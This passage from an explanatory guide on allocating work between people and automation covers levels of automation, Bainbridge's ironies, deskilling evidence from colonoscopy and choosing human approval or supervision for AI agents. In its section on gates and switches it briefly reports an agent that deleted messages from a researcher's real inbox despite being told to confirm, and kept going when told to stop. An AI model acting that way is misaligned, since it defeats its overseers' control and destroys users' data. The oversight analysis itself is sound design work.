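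Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, with a computer that helped them follow written procedures. Each crew used it at four degrees of automation, starting with none. During a test of the plant's pressure relief valves, one valve stuck open and the computer could not continue. The crew had to close a second valve to block the flow. The stuck valve caused trouble again when the researchers added another fault, and a third time when the reactor shut down.

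More automation did not measurably change the crews' workload or how well they handled the failure. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment was not a proper test because the valve failed rather than the procedure computer, and a working computer might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. But another defender of the lumberjack effect considers the stuck valve a fair test, because automation in real plants and aircraft often fails when something it depends on fails.

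The measure of situation awareness is a bigger problem. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues observe that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight.

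Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the second objection by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. They now had ample statistical power and still found no effect on response time or performance. Critics have since pointed out that every crew faced a stuck valve four times and may have come to expect it. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the solution was far from obvious, and that some crews never found it.

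The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the lumberjack effect applies everywhere, but less reason to ignore it. These operators worked in crews, followed written procedures and trained for emergencies. A clerk who checks an AI's output alone, between other jobs, has none of those advantages. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces, so a designer cannot settle it for a new system by citing either side.

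### Whether levels mislead designers

Other critics object to the levels themselves. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the defence department, recommended that the department abandon them. It argued that levels draw attention to the computer, when what matters is how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also imply that a whole vehicle runs at one level, but a drone may hold its altitude without help while a person picks every destination.

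In a 2013 article on myths about autonomous systems, Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues made the related argument that a machine is autonomous only with respect to particular tasks in particular circumstances. A robot vacuum cleaner that needs no help in an empty room may get stuck on a rug and need someone to free it, so its level of autonomy can change even when the machine stays the same.

Some industries have tried levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had taught pilots a simple ordered set of levels. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids in many combinations, which do not fall into a single order. Several airlines dropped the levels and told pilots to use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had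 spent several meetings reviewing the levels with colleagues asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

Levels of automation also leave some design questions unanswered. Jamieson and Skraaning encountered two while planning a highly automated nuclear plant: whether operators should deal with many automatic devices separately or through a single agent, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it.

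Cummings defends the levels, replying that nobody meant them to be rigid criteria. Engineers with no training in human factors tend to automate as much as they can, and the levels showed them the alternatives and gave them terms for debating them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simpler or more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can address some of the doubts about using it in design.

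In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) treat each level of automation as a version of a car that can take a certain set of actions, such as warning the driver or braking. They build a simplified model of the driver from a simulation of human thinking. A program then searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. If it finds none, the designers give the car more actions or improve the driver model. The result is only as good as that model, but designers can test a level defined this way.

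The critics are right that a level of automation is a poor grade for a whole machine, mostly because it combines the settings for many decisions into one number. Their objection is less convincing for a single decision, since a system that makes suggestions and lets the doctor choose is plainly a different design from one that acts unless the doctor objects.

### Scales for AI agents

An AI agent repeats the four stages many times in one job. It reads some files, works out what is wrong, chooses a change and makes it, then reads the result and starts again. Several researchers have proposed new scales for such systems.

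In 2025 Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, of the University of Washington, defined five levels by the role of the user:

| User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and either can take over a part |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
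| Approver | The agent works alone, and asks only when it is stuck or the action is risky |
| Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch and stop it |

The middle roles are the most useful addition. In the 1978 levels, the computer offers something and the person accepts it, refuses it or says nothing. An agent in a middle role can also ask the user which of two customers matters more, or hand back half of a document for the user to finish. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from ability, since a developer can give a very capable agent little freedom. A better model therefore does not automatically call for a higher level of autonomy.

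Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, also writing in 2025, describe agents by their autonomy and also by how much they can affect their surroundings, how complex their goals are and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An agent's effect on its surroundings matters a great deal to a designer. An agent that edits a copy of a database may leave the user in exactly the same role as one that edits the real database, but their mistakes have very different consequences.

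Assigning a single role for a whole agent brings back the drone problem. A sensible design for a programming agent might let it read files freely, edit them while the user watches, and publish only with the user's approval. The user would then be an observer of edits and an approver of publishing, so the five roles work best as labels for kinds of action.

Choi and Kim's scale is narrower, covering computers that guide operators through procedures in small nuclear reactors, but it still separates the stages. Each of its six levels combines a setting for information, one for decisions and one for action. At level 3, the computer works out which branch of a procedure applies and recommends it, and the operator does everything by hand. At level 4, the computer carries out a block of steps after the operator presses a button.

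Choi and Kim place the tipping point between these two levels because the computer first acts at level 4. In the meta-analysis, the danger begins one step earlier, when the computer starts to recommend what to do. On that evidence, leaving the final action to a person does not necessarily avoid the problem, because an operator who always carries out the recommended branch by hand may already be losing track of why it is the right one.

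### Picking a profile

A designer should choose a separate profile for each kind of case the system will meet, and judge each profile mainly by its effect on the system's users, which is the criterion used in *Designing automation for human use* (online 2010), a paper on the four-stage model. In practice, this means treating the first two stages differently from the last two.

Designers can automate the acquisition and analysis of information as far as tests of the machine justify, provided people can still see the original evidence. Simple aids can help people notice when more advanced ones fail. In a simulation of air traffic control with 192 participants, people noticed a failure of software that kept aircraft apart about 24 seconds sooner when a second aid still highlighted the aircraft in conflict. When the highlighting failed as well, they missed the problem more often than people who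 had never had the highlighting. Aids that rely on the same data or the same model may well fail together, so a second one adds less protection than it seems to.

At the decision stage, the level of automation should depend on who would have to put things right if the machine stopped or made a mistake. If a person would, that person should normally keep choosing the action, or at least choose it often enough to stay familiar with the work. If no person could respond in time, as with an emergency reactor shutdown, designers should automate the decision and provide a backup that does not depend on a quick human reaction.

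Many decisions fall between these cases, and the designer has to weigh the gain in routine cases against the harm from failures. Suppose an office lets an AI pay 1,000 invoices without approval and saves two minutes on each, or about 33 hours in total. If three payments go wrong that an approver would have stopped, the change is worthwhile only if each error creates less than about 11 hours of extra work. This comparison excludes errors that the approver would have missed anyway. The hard part is estimating how many errors the approver would have caught.

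The right amount of automation can differ between routine work and emergencies in the same plant. Choi and Kim suggest more automation for normal procedures, because long hours of monitoring wear down operators' attention, and less for emergency procedures, where operators need to understand the situation and keep their authority. Their suggestion assumes reactors that stay safe for a long time without human action; one design needs none for 72 hours. In an older plant where operators have only minutes to act, the same reasoning could favour more automation in an emergency.

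## Checking what job is left for the person

Suppose the designers of an invoice system assign its functions one by one. An AI reads the invoices, matches them to orders and pays them, because it is faster than a clerk and makes fewer mistakes. The clerk handles the invoices the AI cannot read and disputes with suppliers, and must stop any payment that looks wrong. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the clerk to settle disputes with suppliers whose ordinary invoices he or she never sees, and to spot a bad payment among the hundreds made every hour.

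This is the leftover problem. Nobody designed the clerk's job, which consists of the tasks that weren't automated, and these are often the hardest part of the work. Designers find it easiest to automate routine cases and emergencies with a clear procedure, so people get the unusual cases, where the machine is least able to give them the help they most need.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation can leave a person with an impossible job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator handles anything abnormal.

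A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in running the plant. A designer who cannot work out how to automate a task also leaves it to the operator. These leftover tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone would do them.

The person usually still has to watch the automatic system, and take over or call for help when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, overcorrect and make the process swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the process like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the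 swings. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now, and some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in a hurry must act before they have had time to do this.

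People cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so watching is harder than it seems. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked how a person can know which decisions to accept if human judgement was too poor to make them.

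This last step is weaker than it seems, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, a clerk can confirm that a supplier exists without repeating all of the AI's work. People and machines also make different mistakes, so a person who does worse overall may still catch some of the machine's errors. Bainbridge's argument does rule out assigning someone to "monitor the AI" without working out how that person would recognise a mistake.

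Bainbridge also described how such a job feels. At one automated plant, the operators ran the process by hand at night unless a manager was there. Operators who keep their skill know they can take over if they have to. For those who lose it, the work is "very boring but very responsible". Ironically, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because the work itself gives operators so little practice.

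Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and add that people who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skills needed to oversee the agent.

### The substitution myth

In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with complex technology, generalized such observations into a criticism of function allocation. They rejected the substitution myth, the belief that automating one task leaves the rest of the work unchanged. They argued that using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected, rather than simply removing a human weakness.

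A clerk who enters invoices by hand learns, without trying to, which suppliers have raised their prices. If an AI enters the invoices, the clerk has to look up the prices before disputing them with a supplier. Automating the data entry has made disputes harder, even though the office still handles them the same way.

Dekker and Woods concluded that developers should stop asking how to divide tasks between people and machines and ask how to make machines work well with people. Gavan Lintern, another human factors researcher, replied that people who give up on function allocation, as this division is called, cannot expect engineers to listen to them. Sheridan had already pointed out that researchers had not yet defined cooperation between people and machines in useful terms.

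Lintern is right that allocating functions is unavoidable. Somebody must decide whether an AI may send money on its own, however well it cooperates with the clerk. But this does not answer the point about how work changes. A designer can accept both points by allocating the functions and then examining the person's job as a new one.

### A check on the whole job

*Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) sets out five requirements that any allocation should meet, however it was made. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) proposes eight measures for finding problems in an allocation. The table restates the requirements as questions about the person's job and lists each measure beside the question it helps most to answer.

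| Requirement | Question to ask | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can do each of their functions | Does the person have the information, time and skill for each duty, including watching the machine? | Functions the machine performs but the person answers for |
| Everyone can do all their functions together | Can the person cope at the busiest moment, and do the duties form a sensible role? | Workload; coherence of the role |
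| The teamwork is reasonable | How much effort goes into instructing, checking and waiting for the machine? | Interruptions by the machine |
| The allocation suits the way the work unfolds | What happens when conditions change suddenly? | How often the person faces unpredicted demands; time the machine spends beyond its limits; the person's freedom to change methods; overall results |
| Designers chose it deliberately | Did anyone choose this job, or is it a leftover? | No number; look for written reasons |

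The first measure in the table depends on the distinction between authority and responsibility. Whoever carries out a function has authority over it, and whoever must answer for the outcome has responsibility. If a machine has authority over a function but a person is responsible for the outcome, the person has to monitor the machine. A list of functions may not show this extra work.

A job can be bad even when its average workload is low. Feigh and Pritchett note that automation generally lowers the average but can create sudden peaks. For instance, when an air traffic controller changes an aircraft's route, the crew may have to reprogram the flight computer while answering the controller and finding new charts. Designers should judge a job by its busiest few minutes, just as fire stations choose their staffing for emergencies.

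The check is most useful before anyone builds the software. Once a company has paid for the technology, it may decide a redesign costs too much and try to fix a bad allocation with procedures and training.

### Redrawing a flight-deck allocation

Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a report to NASA, applied the eight measures to an airliner descending towards Los Angeles. A computer model played the pilot as well as the automation. It compared four allocations:

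- **Highly automated:** the flight computer receives the controller's instructions and flies the route, while the pilot confirms and monitors.
- **Mostly automated:** the pilot receives the instructions and types them into the flight computer, which flies the route.
- **Mixed:** the computer steers along the route, and the pilot sets the altitude and speed.
- **Mostly manual:** the pilot sets the heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot holds them.

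| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the machine performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coherence | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

Coherence here is the share of the model's 21 functions that belong wholly to the pilot or wholly to the machine. The figure depends on how the modeller divides the work into functions, so it is useful only for comparing allocations within one model. An interruption is an alert that arrives while the pilot is busy with a checklist or briefing.

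The highly automated version fails the check in several places, although it looks attractive on a comparison of abilities. The pilot is responsible for the descent path, the waypoints and the communication with controllers, while the machine carries out all three. The pilot's total load is not significantly lower than in the mostly manual version, because monitoring replaces flying. When the flight becomes difficult and the simulated pilot has too much to do, monitoring the machine is usually the first task the pilot drops. Johnson built that priority into the model, so it is a plausible assumption rather than a finding.

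The highly automated version also performs poorly when a controller's permission to descend comes later than planned. The flight computer limits how steeply the aircraft descends unless the pilot reprograms it. As a result, the aircraft spent over 40% longer far from its planned path than in the mixed and mostly manual versions, where the pilot could set the rate of descent directly.

The smallest useful change is to give communication back to the pilot, which produces the mostly automated version. The pilot is then responsible for one fewer function that the machine performs, and the role becomes slightly more coherent with hardly any more interruptions. The late descent is still a problem, so the designer should also give the pilot a quick way to set the rate of descent.

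Giving the pilot still more work is not clearly better. The mixed version lost the gain in coherence, brought more than four times as many interruptions and gave the pilot the most work. It and the mostly manual version also did worse in an unexpected tailwind, where the flight computer's constant small corrections helped. Johnson did not simulate the mostly automated version with a quick control for the descent, so a designer would have to test that combination with real pilots.

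### Evidence that people lose skill

A simulation of one descent cannot show how a person's skill changes over months. The best-known recent evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

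In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

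| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, but the study cannot establish this because it had no comparison group of centres without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors or different patients could account for some of the fall. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. They acknowledge that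 the large falls at the two centres with the highest initial rates could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The detection rate with AI is another reason for caution, because it was no higher than the earlier rate without AI, even though these tools raise detection in randomised trials. The doctors might have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, but it is at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

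Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. They followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and compared 4,712 patients matched for similar characteristics. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. The study ran much longer than the Polish one, but it was also observational and covered only one centre.

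Research in 2026 has not settled whether clinicians keep their skills. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one, and called its result an early signal. It did not count the null result from Okumura and colleagues. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reported on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI became available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. These figures show the benefit of having AI, but the study did not test how the doctors who had it performed without it.

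The evidence on experienced doctors is therefore mixed, and it concerns one narrow visual skill. An editorial published with the US study raised a separate worry about trainees, who could come to rely on AI that hides their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

### Practice and its cost

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want organisations that use AI agents to preserve people's skills in the underlying work, and to rotate overseers before their attention fades.

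When people practise on real cases without the machine, they lose whatever it would have added. If the clerk in the invoice office handled 50 of every 1,000 invoices by hand, at five minutes each, it would take only about four hours. The loss is more serious in colonoscopy. Judging by the change at the US hospitals, doctors who did 100 examinations without AI would miss adenomas in four or five more patients than they would with it. A hospital could justify that only if its doctors were losing a good deal of skill and were likely to need it.

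The Polish results also raise doubt about whether manual practice works. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. If the AI did cause the fall in detection, this frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is attention more than lost ability, and extra practice may not help.

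For some tasks, a person can practise without giving up the machine's help. For example, a radiologist can study a scan before seeing the AI's marks. Reading the scan this way takes longer, but the AI's marks are still used in the patient's care.

People can train on simulators without risk to real cases. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but teaching fast, accurate reactions requires an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in working out unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

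Sometimes it is better to remove the duty to take over than to train someone for it. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically. Some failures develop too fast for a person to handle. If engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response to them and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

### The moral crumple zone

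A person who cannot do the job left to them may still get the blame when it goes wrong. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this position the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

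One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots unexpectedly had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the crew never regained control. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. This was pilot error, but the people who designed the job and the training had left the crew badly prepared to take over from the autopilot.

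Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. The crew of flight 447 had working controls, and a supervisor who ignores a clear warning with plenty of time to act deserves some of the blame. Some responsibility may also make people more careful, but it cannot give them the information or time to act well. Feigh and Pritchett explain that a person who cannot judge the machine has to trust it, and if that trust proves wrong, others blame human error, even though the allocation of tasks caused the mistake.

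For each function that a machine performs and a person answers for, the designer should therefore write down what the person would see if it went wrong, what they could do about it, and how long they would have. If the clerk in the invoice office would see only a list of completed payments, the clerk could not prevent a bad one. The office should either give the clerk a real chance to stop payments or make the manager who chose the system answer for them.

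## Choosing between human approval and human supervision

An office that wants its clerk to be able to stop bad payments can use approval or supervision. With approval, the clerk is in the loop, and the office holds each payment until the clerk accepts it. With supervision, the clerk is on the loop, and payments go out by default while the clerk watches for bad ones and stops them. Both arrangements may use the same screen, but they work very differently when the clerk is busy, mistaken or away.

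### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux, who wrote with the EU's AI rules in mind, base the distinction on whether the process can produce an effective output without the person. A decision that exists on paper but has no force until somebody signs it is not yet effective, so the signature is a necessary part of the process even if the signer never refuses.

Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. A designer can tell which role a person has by asking what the machine would do if that person went home. The person is a gate if the machine would wait, and a switch if it would carry on and the person could intervene when present.

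Sometimes a person has no way to intervene. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. No software enforced either instruction, so the researcher could neither block the deletions in advance nor stop them once they began. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which several national cyber agencies wrote together, advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

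The timed veto at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale is the borderline case. If the person is absent, the action goes ahead once the time to object runs out, so the person is a switch. This is true even though the veto can look like approval on screen, with one button to accept and another to refuse. Baum and Laux therefore see a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6, although they are only one step apart on the scale. If the machine instead dropped the action when the time ran out, the person would be a gate.

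A timed veto also has a drawback of each arrangement. With a ten-minute window, every payment may be ten minutes late, as with human approval, and a bad one still goes out if nobody is looking, as with human supervision. A timed veto makes most sense where a short delay does little harm and someone is usually there.

Baum and Laux are less convincing about batches. They count it as supervision when a machine makes many decisions and releases them only after a person has reviewed the batch. By their own test this is approval, because nothing goes out if the reviewer stays away. It would be supervision if the batch went out at a set time whether or not anyone had reviewed it.

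### Supervision during, after and before operation

People can supervise a system during operation, afterwards or beforehand, which Baum and Laux call synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory supervision. If an AI agent issues refunds for a shop, a synchronous supervisor watches the refunds and stops any that look wrong. An asynchronous supervisor reads the week's log and tightens the settings if refunds for lost parcels have been too generous. An anticipatory supervisor sets limits in advance, such as a maximum of £50 per refund, and revises them in light of the results. If nobody could revise the limit, Baum and Laux would call it ordinary design rather than supervision.

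Only supervision during operation can stop a particular refund. A weekly review may help the shop recover some money, but it mainly improves later decisions. Limits set in advance apply to every refund, even at night, but they prevent only mistakes that somebody foresaw. Baum and Laux suggest that such limits may still work for agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to follow.

People who use agents combine all three forms of oversight. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe setting constraints in advance, following the agent's work as it happens and reviewing the result. They adjust the amount of oversight to the risk, their trust in the agent and the time available. Other jobs use only one form, such as the periodic reviews in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026).

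Yan tested how well people without a software background use limits set in advance. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of these belonged to the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. (In a third group, an AI model decided which actions needed a person's approval.)

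People who approved each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks, while those who set rules blocked only about 40%. Most of the rules set no limits in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which turned supervision back into approval. They then approved two-thirds of the unassigned actions that came up. Only 15 of the 148 that went ahead were permitted by an "allow" rule. Not all of the unassigned actions were harmful. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many may have wanted. Still, a shop that relies on limits set in advance should check that they have been set.

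### Absence, delay, volume and responsibility

Work that needs human approval stops when the approver is absent, while work under human supervision continues without the supervisor, along with any mistakes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the Singapore government agency that oversees the digital industry, recommends denying actions by default when the people who should approve them are unreachable.

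Requiring human approval is less safe when the approver is inattentive than when they are absent. Nothing goes ahead while the approver is absent, but someone who clicks "approve" without reading lets every mistake through. Approval then gives no more protection than a sleeping supervisor and takes more time.

Approval delays every action, including the correct ones, until the approver gets to it, while supervision delays only the actions that the supervisor stops. The difference in delay grows with the number of actions, because each one adds to an approver's work, whereas a supervisor's work grows mainly with the number of alerts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when people have too much to approve. The paper rules out approving each action of an agent that plans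 and acts over a long task.

Supervision spares people the routine cases but makes them decide whether to intervene. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) describes an exercise about a future system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through a case in which an aircraft lost radio contact near a stream of rush-hour traffic. The controllers considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft, then only the leading ones, then just issuing a warning, but could not agree on any option. Intervening early was hard to justify because nobody yet knew whether there would be a conflict, and intervening late would have been hard to carry out.

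The exercise had six participants and no time limit, so it does not show how often this happens, but other supervisors face the same dilemma. For example, a clerk who stops a legitimate payment annoys the supplier, but if the clerk waits for proof of a problem, the money may already be gone.

Responsibility is harder to divide. An approver contributes to every outcome, while a supervisor contributes only to those he or she changes. But contributing to an outcome is not the same as deserving blame for it, so Baum and Laux are right not to conclude that approvers answer for mistakes under approval and designers answer for them under supervision. An approver with four seconds and one line of text for each case can end up in a moral crumple zone just as a supervisor can. IMDA gives an example from the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, where staff must check and approve the reports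 that an AI system drafts, but the project's owner remains accountable for making sure that the human oversight is adequate.

### Five questions about each action

A designer can choose between approval and supervision by asking five questions about each kind of action, in this order:

1. Is the harm reversible?
2. How long is it from the action to the harm?
3. How many such actions are there in an hour?
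4. Can the person judge a case from what the screen shows?
5. Is delay itself dangerous?

If someone can undo an action completely and easily, supervision is enough. Designers can often make an action reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, which only hide a deleted file at first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) holds that irreversible actions, including sending emails and making purchases, always warrant approval. Approving every email would be impractical for a shop that sends thousands of delivery notices a day. The Australian Signals Directorate gives more useful advice, which is to consider reversibility together with the size and likelihood of the harm.

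If nobody can undo the harm, the designer needs to know how much time there is to prevent it. A bank transfer scheduled for midnight may leave a supervisor hours to cancel it, while a password posted on a public website leaves almost no time. When the harm comes too soon for a supervisor to notice and react, the designer has to rely on approval or on limits set in advance.

A person who must approve 60 actions an hour has at most a minute for each, and someone who must approve 600 has at most six seconds. If careful reading takes longer, the organisation can employ more approvers or require approval for fewer actions, for instance only payments above a set amount.

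Even with enough time, an approver may not recognise a bad action. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports an experiment in which 30 pilots flew simulated descents and the automation proposed actions that would cause a conflict. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially when they were short of time or when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out a controller's instruction. If the approver cannot judge the case, requiring approval does little except delay the action and expose the approver to blame. The designer should provide better evidence, send the case to someone with the right knowledge, or prohibit the action.

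The question about delay comes last because it matters most when the other answers favour approval. If waiting is more dangerous than an occasional mistake, the machine should act by default, even if nobody can undo what it does.

Some of these questions also affect which kind of automation airline pilots prefer. In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 pilots strongly preferred automation that needs their consent, mainly because they wanted control. When time was short, their workload was high or the task was not critical, they shifted towards automation that acts on its own and lets them intervene. The survey collected opinions about safety and did not measure it. High workload is a doubtful reason to choose supervision, since a busy pilot may not notice an action that needs to be stopped.

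### An agent that issues refunds and deletes accounts

Suppose that the shop's AI agent can issue refunds and delete customers' accounts, and that 10 of every 1,000 actions it takes are wrong (all figures here are invented). An approver who catches 70% of the wrong actions lets 3 through. A supervisor who gets an alert for half of the wrong actions, and stops 60% of those in time, lets 7 through. If nobody is at the desk, all 1,000 actions are delayed under approval, whereas under supervision they all go ahead on time, including the 10 wrong ones.

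When somebody is there, approval prevents four more mistakes than supervision. If each approval takes 30 seconds, 1,000 of them take more than eight hours. A supervisor who receives 50 alerts, most of them false, and spends a minute on each needs 50 minutes. Approval therefore takes nearly two extra hours of work for each additional mistake it prevents. It also delays 990 correct actions. Even if labour were free, approval would be worthwhile only if a wrong action did at least about 250 times as much harm as delaying a correct one (990 divided by 4).

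Preventing a wrong £20 refund does not justify two hours of work, but preventing the deletion of the wrong customer's account might. Suppose 980 of the actions are refunds, 8 of them wrong, and 20 are deletions, 2 of them wrong. The shop could require approval only for deletions. The table shows the average results, assuming people catch the same share of each kind of mistake.

| Arrangement | Wrong refunds left | Wrong deletions left | Staff time | With nobody at the desk |
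|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 2.4 | 0.6 | 8 h 20 min | 1,000 actions wait |
| Supervise everything | 5.6 | 1.4 | 50 min | 10 wrong actions go ahead |
| Approve deletions, supervise refunds | 5.6 | 0.6 | 1 h | 8 wrong refunds go ahead and 20 deletions wait |

The mixed arrangement lets through no more wrong deletions than full approval, and takes about an eighth of the time.

The five questions lead to the same arrangement. The shop can recover most wrong refunds or absorb the loss. Deletions are permanent and take effect at once, but they are rare, an employee can check each one against the customer's request, and the customer can wait a day. If the agent instead deactivated accounts and erased them a month later, the shop could reverse mistakes during that month, and supervision might be enough for deletions too.

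### When waiting is the greater risk

Supervision can be safer than approval when a delay is dangerous, as in emergency braking. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who took two seconds to approve braking would add 56 metres to the stopping distance. Braking by mistake is also dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time. But a delay can cause the crash that the system is meant to prevent, so a mistake is far less than 250 times as harmful as a delay.

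The driver also cannot supervise the braking as it happens. Baum and Laux observe that it is too fast for anyone to correct, but that people can supervise it in advance, for example by adjusting the system's sensitivity.

Missile defence can leave just as little time, and its mistakes are worse. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, which may be too little time for a crew to consider a request for approval. Yet if the system shoots down an airliner it mistook for a missile, nobody can undo the result. The commander can set limits in advance on where the system may fire, at what kinds of target, and when the crew may let it act by default. If the system detects a target several minutes away, the crew may have time to decide whether to approve the shot.

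Approval can also be the weaker choice when there is plenty of time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. An approver with that record would fail to stop between 8 and 9 of the shop's 10 wrong actions, more than the supervisor's 7. The testers' own files were not at risk, so people may be more careful in real work. The test also compared approvers with a machine, not with human supervisors. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

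### Choosing a pattern for each action

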